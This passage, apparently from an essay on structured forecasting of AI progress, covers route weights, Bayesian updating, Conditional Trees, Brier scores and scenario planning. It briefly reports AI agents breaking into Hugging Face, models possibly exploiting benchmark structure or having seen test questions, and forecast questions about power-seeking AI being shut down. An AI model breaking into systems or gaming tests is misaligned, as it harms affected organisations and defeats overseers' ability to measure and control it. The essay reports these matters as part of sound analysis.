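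Three disputes produce these positions. The most important for the example is whether larger versions of present designs can reach general intelligence. Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence would come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both sides expect benchmark scores to rise, so higher scores alone would do little to settle the dispute. A better test would be whether the models also improve at unfamiliar problems and long chains of causal reasoning. However, researchers still lack good ways to distinguish real understanding of a new problem from a clever combination of familiar ones.

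Experts also disagree about how quickly a capable AI system would change the economy. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but a study of Danish workers found hardly any effect on the labor market through early 2024. This evidence does little to settle the disagreement, because people who expect rapid change can reply that new technologies often take years to affect productivity, and that a more capable system could remove the barriers to its own adoption.

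The remaining dispute is over how fast AI would improve after reaching human level. Some experts expect gradual progress over several years, others expect AI research to speed itself up within months, and still others think shortages of hardware, data or ideas would slow progress. Sarma and colleagues would track how much of AI research is automated. They add that if discoveries are also becoming harder to make, more automation might only keep progress at its present rate.

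The archetypes can't be used directly as the routes in a weighted forecast, because they overlap. Someone can be a scaling maximalist about technology and an economic skeptic about its effects. The example milestone concerns capability, so only the dispute over present designs matters much. Scaling maximalists would favor the route that extends present methods. Paradigm shift advocates would be split between the route that needs one new technique and the route that needs several.

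A forecaster can now fill in the numbers. Those below are illustrative, not estimates from any source.

| Route | Weight | Chance of the milestone by the end of 2028 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods extended | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| One new technique needed | 35% | 30% | 10.5% |
| Several techniques missing | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 47% |

We can roughly check the 30% against past discoveries. If new paradigms have arrived at a constant rate of three in 14 years, the chance of another within two years is 35%. Lindy's law, counting from the transformer, gives 18%. Both figures should be lower because the next breakthrough might solve some other problem, but higher because many researchers are working on this one. So 30% is plausible but perhaps a little high.

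The table also shows which judgments matter most. Moving ten points of weight from the first route to the second lowers the total by four points, while doubling the chance on the last route, from 10% to 20%, raises it by only 1.5 points. A forecaster with limited time should therefore spend most of it on whether present methods are enough, and very little on what happens if several techniques are missing.

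### Conditional trees

Forecasters can think of many possible indicators, but most would hardly change the forecast. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, tested a method for finding the few that would. The study applied it to the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the population to below 5,000. That date is much further off than any milestone discussed here, but the method works for any question that takes a long time to answer.

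A conditional tree begins with a person's present estimate for the "ultimate question", then branches on earlier events, with a revised estimate at the end of each branch. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by a certain year, such as 2030, and would greatly change the person's estimate. The interviewee chose the best event, added detail and gave a revised estimate. They then repeated this for later years. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

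A team of question writers turned the results into 75 forecasting questions. Making an idea checkable could change it considerably. One suggestion was to watch for AI systems that independently buy over $1 million worth of goods or services a year. A company with at least $500 million in revenue can meet the finished question's condition by reporting that AI handles 40% of its purchasing. The writers adjusted thresholds partly to keep the answers uncertain, since people learn little when an event they already expect happens.

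The researchers measured a question's value by how far a person should expect the answer to move their estimate. Let p be the current probability of extinction and c the probability of the earlier event. Let q be the revised probability if that event happens and r the revised probability if it doesn't. The value is then

c × D(q, p) + (1 − c) × D(r, p)

with

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

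D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability estimate differs from another. Dividing the question's value by its maximum, the value of learning the ultimate answer, gives the share of a person's uncertainty that the question should remove on average.

For example, one superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, and the chance that by 2030 AI systems would keep large numbers of people from using their money, voting, traveling, going online, or getting certain homes or jobs at 0.5%. If that happened, their estimate of extinction would rise to 10%. If it didn't, the estimate would have to fall to about 0.05%, so that the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, still averaged 0.1%. The formula gives a value of 0.0020 out of a possible 0.0079, or 25% of this person's uncertainty. The value is this high, even though the event was very unlikely,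 because the event would have raised the estimate a hundredfold.

Eight superforecasters first rated all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. McCaslin and colleagues used these ratings to choose a smaller set, and the superforecasters then spent roughly 20 minutes on each question. At this stage they rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold, chosen mainly for their popularity. Eleven experts who were worried about AI rated some of the same questions. The table gives the average share of uncertainty that each of several questions would remove.

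| Question | Source | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people by 2050 and the response is ineffective | Interviews | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel or other services by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers shut down an expensive, power-seeking AI system by 2050 | Interviews | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| No AGI that passes tests of safe behavior exists by 2070 | Interviews | 0.37% | 14.71% |
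| AI passes a well-known version of the Turing test before 2030 | Website | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI matches human intelligence before 2040 | Website | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher with the superforecasters than any of the ten website questions. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the website questions, a statistically significant difference. Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but that result could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

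The ninefold advantage depends heavily on a few answers. Without the superforecaster who gave the 25% rating, the average for that question falls from 3.55% to about 0.5%, and the overall advantage shrinks by about a third. The comparison also favored the interviews, because most of their 13 questions had been selected for high value, while the website questions were selected mainly for popularity. As a check, McCaslin and colleagues included two interview questions chosen at random from those rated low during selection. One scored 0.26%, higher than eight of the ten popular questions, but the other scored 0.02%, lower than seven of them. Interviews followed by careful selection seem to produce useful questions, but two questions are too few to show how a typical interview question compares with a popular one.

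The value of a question also depends on what a person already believes. On average, the experts put the chance of extinction at about 17% and the superforecasters put it at 0.25%. Learning whether AI matches human intelligence before 2040 would remove 30 times as much uncertainty for the experts as for the superforecasters. Only four to six experts rated each question, so the exact figures mean little, but people who disagree about AI probably need different indicators. For such cases, McCaslin and colleagues propose a second measure, which is how much an answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. That measure would be better for choosing questions to put to Kokotajlo and Erdil.

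In a later survey, seven of the superforecasters came very close to structured uncertainty. They gave a probability to each of the 16 combinations of outcomes for four of the best questions, and estimated the chance of extinction under each combination. The 16 probabilities had to add up to 100%, and the researchers showed each person the overall chance of extinction that their answers implied. The average was 0.94%. It would be about 11 times as high if all four events happened and less than a third as high if none did.

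Two of the seven had raised their overall estimates about fourfold since the earlier survey, one of them from 1% to 4.2%. Recent events may have changed their minds, or the exercise may have. If the exercise did, people partly work out their opinions by filling in a tree, and their first numbers deserve less trust than later ones.

People also find conditional forecasts difficult. Someone might give an event a 30% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if that event happens, but put the overall chance of extinction at 2%, which is impossible because the event alone contributes 3%. The survey software flagged such errors for people to correct, but it couldn't check whether the corrected numbers were good estimates. The questions that the superforecasters rated in detail start to resolve in 2030, when researchers can check whether people change their estimates as they said they would. With a forecast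 of the next AI milestone, researchers could check this much sooner.

### Signs of a fast or slow timeline

In *Are we on the brink of AGI?* (2025), Steve Newman looks for indicators by comparing a slow timeline with a fast one, without formally measuring the indicators' value. On the slow timeline, AI companies run short of data and gain less from larger models, AI struggles with problems that aren't neatly defined, and progress is incremental through 2035. On the fast timeline, AGI could arrive by 2028. Three of the differences between the timelines are useful for the example milestone.

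Progress on messy, real-world problems would be evidence for the fast timeline. In the example, it would also be evidence for the route that extends present methods, because most jobs at a firm involve work that no program can check. The useless evaluations that AI models designed for METR are evidence for the slow timeline.

Like METR's findings at Anthropic, AI systems that greatly speed up AI research would favor the fast timeline. But they would be only weak evidence about which route is the real one. If researchers need a new technique, faster research should help them find it sooner, so it mainly raises the conditional chances for each route and does little to shift the weights between routes.

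People in the LessWrong discussion disagreed about what would count as a speedup. One gave a 20% chance that by January 2027 AI would help an AI company's researchers as much as if they all worked ten times faster. A skeptic replied that research depends mostly on choosing the right ideas and having enough computing power to test them. He thought AI systems that handled the engineering might make researchers twice as productive, but not ten times. The indicator should measure how quickly the company gets results, because counting the code that AI writes can't settle this disagreement.

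A breakthrough in continual learning is the most direct of the three signs. It would favor the fast timeline and make the milestone much more likely by the route that needs one new technique. Its absence is much weaker evidence, because a breakthrough could come suddenly after years without visible progress.

The skeptic also thought that AI models had hardly improved at innovation or reliability since the early GPT models. Another participant answered that users might not notice steady improvement. Suppose GPT-2 was four standard deviations below the average person at such skills, GPT-3 three, GPT-4 two and o1 one. Each model would be much better than the last, but all of them would still fail at work that requires an average person's ability. An indicator that only records success or failure would show no progress until just before the milestone, while a graded score would show it much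 earlier.

### Updating the weights

In the example, a good graded indicator is how much an AI system improves during its three months at a firm, as a percentage of how much the employee improves. Suppose this percentage does not rise for a year. The forecaster needs to estimate, preferably before the year begins, how likely that result would be on each route. As an illustration, the chance might be 20% if present methods are enough, 50% if one technique is missing, and 60% if several are. The last figure is below 100% because better notes could still produce some gains.

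Under Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies each weight by the corresponding chance, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the new weights add up to 100%.

| Route | Old weight | Chance of a year without gains | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods extended | 50% | 0.2 | 0.100 | 27% |
| One new technique needed | 35% | 0.5 | 0.175 | 48% |
| Several techniques missing | 15% | 0.6 | 0.090 | 25% |
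| Total | 100% | | 0.365 | 100% |

With the same conditional chances as before, the probability of the milestone is

0.27 × 70% + 0.48 × 30% + 0.25 × 10% = 36%

The forecast falls from 47% to 36%, mainly because the route with the best chance has lost almost half its weight. A year without gains is almost equally likely whether one technique is missing or several, so it barely helps to distinguish those two routes. A forecaster would need another indicator to do that.

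If there had been gains, the same calculation would have raised the forecast to 53%. The forecaster had put the probability of a year without gains at 36.5%, so the weighted average of the two possible forecasts is 0.365 × 36% + 0.635 × 53%, or 47%, which matches the original forecast. This check is useful because someone who expects next year's news to lower the forecast on average should lower it now.

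This indicator can move the forecast by 11 points, but by the measure that McCaslin and colleagues used, it would remove only about 2% of the forecaster's uncertainty. Even so, it would have ranked third among the questions that the superforecasters rated. Most single indicators are weak, so a forecaster needs several.

The new forecast of 36% is still too high, because the conditional chances should change as well. With only one year left before the deadline, there would be less time to find and test a technique. Even if present methods are enough in principle, a year without gains suggests that they are working more slowly than expected. If the three chances fell to 50%, 20% and 5%, the forecast would be about 25%. These numbers are also illustrative, but the shorter deadline and slower progress could lower the forecast by as much as the change in weights did.

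Forecasters should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If several firms then complain that their AI systems aren't learning on the job, and these are the firms that supplied the data, the complaints add almost no new evidence. A forecaster who treated them as a second, independent year without gains would cut the weight on present methods to 12% and, with the original conditional chances, the forecast to 28%. A safer approach would be to estimate how likely the data and the complaints are together on each route, and then update once.

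## What a structured forecast is good for

The forecast in the example began at 47%, close to a coin toss, so a firm deciding what to do about AI could fairly ask why anyone should list routes, weights and indicators to get that number. Palmer and Richardson (2014) argue in *Decisions, decisions…!* that the sole purpose of a weather forecast is to help people make decisions, quoting the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who wrote in 1993 that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value." Weather forecasters have developed ways to measure how much a forecast helps, and the same methods work for AI.

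### Three tests of a forecast

A usable forecast must be calibrated, be more informative than a coin toss, and affect some decision. Murphy's list, as given in *Forecast Verification* by the Australian weather and climate research center CAWCR, also requires a forecast to match the forecaster's best judgment. This matters for AI, where forecasters may be tempted to adjust a strange number to make it sound reasonable.

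Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If half the events on a list happen, someone who gives each of them a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and has told nobody anything. The Brier score also takes account of how much a forecast says:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. A forecast of 47% scores 0.281 if the milestone arrives and 0.221 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 47%, its average score is 0.249, almost the same as for a 50% forecast.

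Palmer and Richardson show what such a small difference is worth. Suppose someone can pay a cost C to avoid a loss L. On average, paying is worthwhile when the probability of the loss is greater than C/L. For example, protection that costs a tenth of the loss is worth buying when the probability is above 10%. Forecasts of 47% and 50% therefore lead to different choices only for people whose ratio of cost to loss lies between those two numbers.

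Murphy showed in 1966 that the Brier score also measures a forecast's value across many users. If their ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecast's average value equals its Brier skill score, which is the fraction by which its Brier score is lower than a baseline forecast's. A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1. The table uses the coin toss as the baseline and assumes all the numbers in the example are correct.

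| What the forecaster knows | Probability stated | Average Brier score | Share of a perfect forecast's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0.250 | 0% |
| Only the overall probability | 47% | 0.249 | 0.4% |
| Whether AI got better at learning on the job this year | 36% or 53% | 0.242 | 3% |
| Which route is the real one | 70%, 30% or 10% | 0.192 | 23% |

Almost all the information is in the conditional forecasts. The last row is an upper limit because nobody can look up the real route. A single indicator gets a forecaster only a small part of the way to that limit, and several good ones would get closer.

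A single milestone can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated, but people can check predictions about the indicators sooner. The forecaster in the example gave a 36.5% chance of a year without gains, and people can score that prediction after a year. With many such predictions, they could begin to judge calibration before any milestone was due.

*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) recommends judging a monsoon forecast's usefulness by measuring whether farmers change their decisions. How much they gain from a forecast depends on that year's weather, so an experiment in one season can't measure the forecast's expected value. An AI milestone also provides only one outcome, so it makes sense to ask whether anyone acted differently because of the forecast.

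### A decision about written notes

Suppose a firm can spend $400,000 documenting how its employees do their work. If AI systems learn to do jobs from written notes by the end of 2028, the documents will save the firm $1 million. If a new technique instead lets AI systems learn by doing the work, the documents will be worthless. The ratio of cost to loss is 40%.

A manager who has only the overall forecast compares 47% with 40% and buys the documents. A manager who assumes a coin toss does the same, so the overall probability doesn't change the choice. But the documents help only if the milestone arrives by extending present methods. That route has a weight of 50% and a 70% chance of reaching the milestone in time, which gives

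0.5 × 0.7 = 35%

The expected saving is $350,000, less than the documents cost, so the firm shouldn't buy them yet.

The indicator also shows when to reconsider. If AI systems get better at learning on the job over the next year, the weight on present methods rises to 63% and the chance that the documents pay off rises to 44%. The expected saving is then $441,000, and the firm should buy. If they don't improve, the chance falls to 19% and the firm should not buy. On average, waiting a year is worth about $26,000, whereas buying at once loses $50,000. This assumes that neither the price nor the saving changes in the meantime.

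### Routes that nobody listed

All of this depends on having the right list of routes. Nuño Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suspects that forecasters of AI often don't have the true hypothesis on their list. He points out that observers in general, including MIRI, failed to predict the rise of large language models.

A forecaster can reserve some weight for routes that nobody has thought of. With a reserve of 10%, the listed routes contribute 0.9 × 47%, or 42%. The milestone's chance on the unlisted routes could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall forecast lies between 42% and 52%. But this range depends on the 10% being right. If the reserve should have been 30%, the range is 33% to 63%.

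People tend to reserve too little probability for causes they haven't listed. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied diagrams that sort the possible reasons a car won't start into branches, and found that people were "quite insensitive" to what the diagrams left out. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) found that when a branch is missing, people don't move all of its probability to the branch for "all other" causes. Causes missing from the diagram don't come to mind easily, so they seem less likely.

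The 1978 experiment also found that splitting a branch in two made it seem more important. Similarly, a forecaster who divides "present methods extended" into better notes and longer training might give the two parts more than 50% in total. Merging and splitting the routes is an easy way to check the weights. Forecasters could also take old lists of routes and count how often AI reached a milestone by a route that wasn't listed.

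If a result was unlikely on every route a forecast listed, that is a sign that a route is missing. For example, the AI 2027 model had given a very low probability to the research speedup reported at Anthropic. Sempere suggests adding the missing route afterwards and recalculating. This is reasonable, but the forecaster already knows the result when choosing the new route's numbers, so the result shouldn't also count as a successful prediction.

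### Weights that look too exact

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) tested whether precise probabilities improve accuracy, using 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament. Replacing the numbers with coarser categories that match common verbal expressions, including some recommended to intelligence analysts, consistently made the forecasts less accurate. This is evidence against an argument that people who write about foreign policy often make for keeping their estimates vague, that the difference between a weight of 50% and one of 45% is meaningless when both are guesses.

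This is good evidence that careful forecasters' numbers are informative, but it doesn't fully carry over to route weights. Tournament questions have definite answers, while people may still disagree about which route led to the milestone after it arrives, and if it doesn't arrive, they may never find out.

Small differences in probability matter most to people who can protect themselves cheaply against a large loss. Weather centers estimate probabilities by running their models many times with slightly different starting conditions. Richardson, in *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, explains that going beyond 30 to 50 runs hardly improves the Brier skill score but can greatly help users whose protection costs little relative to their potential loss. With 50 runs, the smallest nonzero probability a forecast can give is 2%, which is too coarse for someone who should act at 1%.

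Often a decision doesn't need an exact weight. The firm's documents are worth buying if the weight on present methods is above 57%, since 0.57 × 0.7 is about 40%. They aren't worth buying at either 45% or 50%, so the firm doesn't need to settle which of those is right. At 55%, which is close to the threshold, it would be worth looking for more evidence.

The greater danger is treating a guess as a known quantity. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's 2020 forecast did this and failed mainly because it underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra had admitted spending less time on the rate of algorithmic progress than on the other main parts of her model, and she had based it largely on one study of image recognition. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn thought the model was overconfident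 because it used single values instead of ranges for quantities like this rate. Ranges might have shown in advance how much the forecast depended on algorithmic progress.

In the example, the 70% chance on the first route should be treated the same way. If it could be from 50% to 90%, the overall forecast ranges from 37% to 57%, and the chance that the firm's documents prove useful ranges from 25% to 45%. The firm would then have a good reason to study that number before refining the weights.

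### Passing the test without the ability

A correct forecast can be useless if AI reaches the milestone without gaining the ability it was meant to measure. François Chollet designed ARC-AGI to test reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles that a model couldn't solve from memory. By February 20, 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85% on a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 70%. Sarma and colleagues say it is unclear whether the models had become better at abstract reasoning or had learned to exploit the test's structure. Their report also lists ARC-AGI-2 among the tests on which AI remains well below expert level. A correct forecast of the 85% score would not have shown whether the models had become better at abstract reasoning or how they compared with experts.

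Models may also have seen the questions before. In one study that Sarma and colleagues cite, researchers removed an answer option from questions in MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, and GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing option 57% of the time.

One remedy is to forecast several overlapping measures and combine them into an index. Sempere credits this idea to the report *Future Indices*. An index makes it harder for one bad test to mislead people, but it costs more, and forecasters may find the near-identical questions dull. The three-month trial at 20 firms is also harder to pass without the ability being tested than a fixed set of puzzles, because its tasks come from real jobs. But developers could still train their systems to do well in such trials. The firm with the documents would learn more from a small trial of its own.

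### Forecasts that change what they predict

Moore's law began as an observation about chips and became a target for the whole industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it. Sarma and colleagues think forecasts of AI could have similar effects by attracting money and talent, or by leading governments to regulate.

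A forecast of disaster can also persuade people to prevent it, and the forecast then looks wrong. Sempere notes that forecasters could instead give the probability of disaster if nobody acts, but nobody can check that forecast once people act.

The pauses at AI companies in 2026 seem to have been mainly reactions to what AI systems had done, so they are better described as a change in the conditions for progress than as an effect of forecasts. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July. Anthropic also reported pausing some of its riskier training, and OpenAI announced a broader pause in September after further incidents with its agents.

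In a closer case, Reuters reported in August that OpenAI had stopped internal work on GPT-6 Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a critical level of capability. But OpenAI was judging a model it already had, not forecasting future progress. Earlier warnings may have made the companies more willing to stop, but showing this would take evidence of what they would have done without the warnings.

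Forecasters can include a pause as a condition. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a long pause, and the milestone has a 35% chance of arriving on time with one and a 50% chance without one. The overall forecast is

0.2 × 35% + 0.8 × 50% = 47%

If the companies then announce a long pause, the forecast falls to 35%. Nothing in the original forecast was wrong, and a reader who knows both numbers can update it without asking the forecaster.

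### Sempere's hurdles three years later

Sempere, a forecaster himself, wrote his essay in 2023, and some of his complaints are now less serious. He wanted researchers to collect data on AI regularly, and Epoch AI and METR now publish much of it. He also worried about questions that nobody can settle until it is too late, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity. That problem remains, but it doesn't apply to a milestone due in 2028.

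Slow feedback is still a problem. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. Someone who always forecasts 0% will have a better record than someone who always forecasts 2% until the catastrophe happens, which takes 50 years on average. If it happens in the fiftieth year, the 2% forecaster's yearly Brier scores add up to 0.98 and the other's to 1, so the more accurate forecaster ends up only slightly ahead. A forecaster who habitually predicts little change can therefore earn an excellent reputation and still fail badly when AI does something new.

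Evidence about long-range forecasts is also hard to interpret. Sempere cites a study in which experts forecast slow-changing features of world politics 25 years ahead and got a Brier score of 0.07, which he considers fairly good. But the score would be less impressive if the events were rare. If 8% of them happened, someone who gave every event an 8% chance would also score about 0.07.

He also complains that people rarely ask for AI forecasts to help them make a particular decision. Forecasters in one tournament predicted how many papers on language processing would appear online by 2030, and it is hard to see who would act differently because of their answers. His complaint still seems largely true. In 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because the forecasts don't show how a decision would change the outcome.

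Sempere's complaint about vague terms such as AGI still applies, and even a plain economic measure can be ambiguous. For instance, to measure how much restaurant work machines have taken over, someone has to decide how to count a new restaurant whose menu was designed for machines.

Finally, most forecasting websites pay badly or not at all, so their forecasters are mainly hobbyists who spend little time on each question. A structured forecast makes this problem worse because it needs many estimates instead of a single probability. The usual scoring rules can also discourage forecasters from sharing what they know. Even so, Sempere thinks forecasting does reasonably well compared with other ways of thinking about AI's future, such as trusting prominent intellectuals.

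### Planning for several futures

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to lay out scenarios rather than to assign probabilities, much as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They divide policies into those that are useful no matter when advanced AI arrives, such as hiring experts who can evaluate AI systems, and those that make sense only on a particular timeline.

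For the second kind, they recommend setting triggers, observable events that prompt planners to reconsider their assumptions. For example, plans that assume a long timeline would need revising if AI completed software projects of several weeks on its own or automated more than half of AI research. Different policies also need different triggers. The trigger for security measures should be what an AI system can do, even before anyone sells it, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists. Help for displaced workers can wait for signs in the labor market, but governments have to build the programs years earlier.

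The first trigger shows how hard these events are to define. The leading models had a time horizon of about one working week in November, so two weeks is only one doubling away. But planners might reasonably say that a two-week horizon isn't the same as completing real two-week projects.

Sarma and colleagues themselves argue that a trigger should start a review rather than automatically set off a fixed action, because people can't know in advance what a threshold will mean or what the right response will be. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated tests meant to last for years, and no single achievement led to a dramatic change in policy. Starting with a review is sensible, but a review with no deadline and no prepared options could easily lead to no action.

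You can plan without assigning probabilities to different futures when one option is best in every plausible future, or when protection is very cheap. Suppose an evaluation team costs $1 million and would prevent a $50 million loss in a rapid takeoff before 2029. The team is worth paying for if the chance of such a takeoff is above 2%. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50% and Erdil puts it at about 20%, so the team is worth funding on either estimate.

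If protection costs $20 million instead, the threshold is 40%. Kokotajlo should pay and Erdil shouldn't, and more scenarios won't help them agree. Limited budgets create the same difficulty even for policies that are useful in every future, because money spent on one isn't available for another. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that the risk of a catastrophe could justify almost any spending on precautions if planners considered only the size of the possible loss.

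Sempere also suspects that scenario planning may assume, even more strongly than forecasting does, that planners know roughly what is coming, and that it may give them no way to notice when all their scenarios are poor. Assigning probabilities to the scenarios helps, because repeated surprises then worsen the planners' score. But planners don't need to do this for every decision. They could hire the evaluation team without precise estimates and reserve the careful work for choices like the $20 million one, where a different probability would change what they do.
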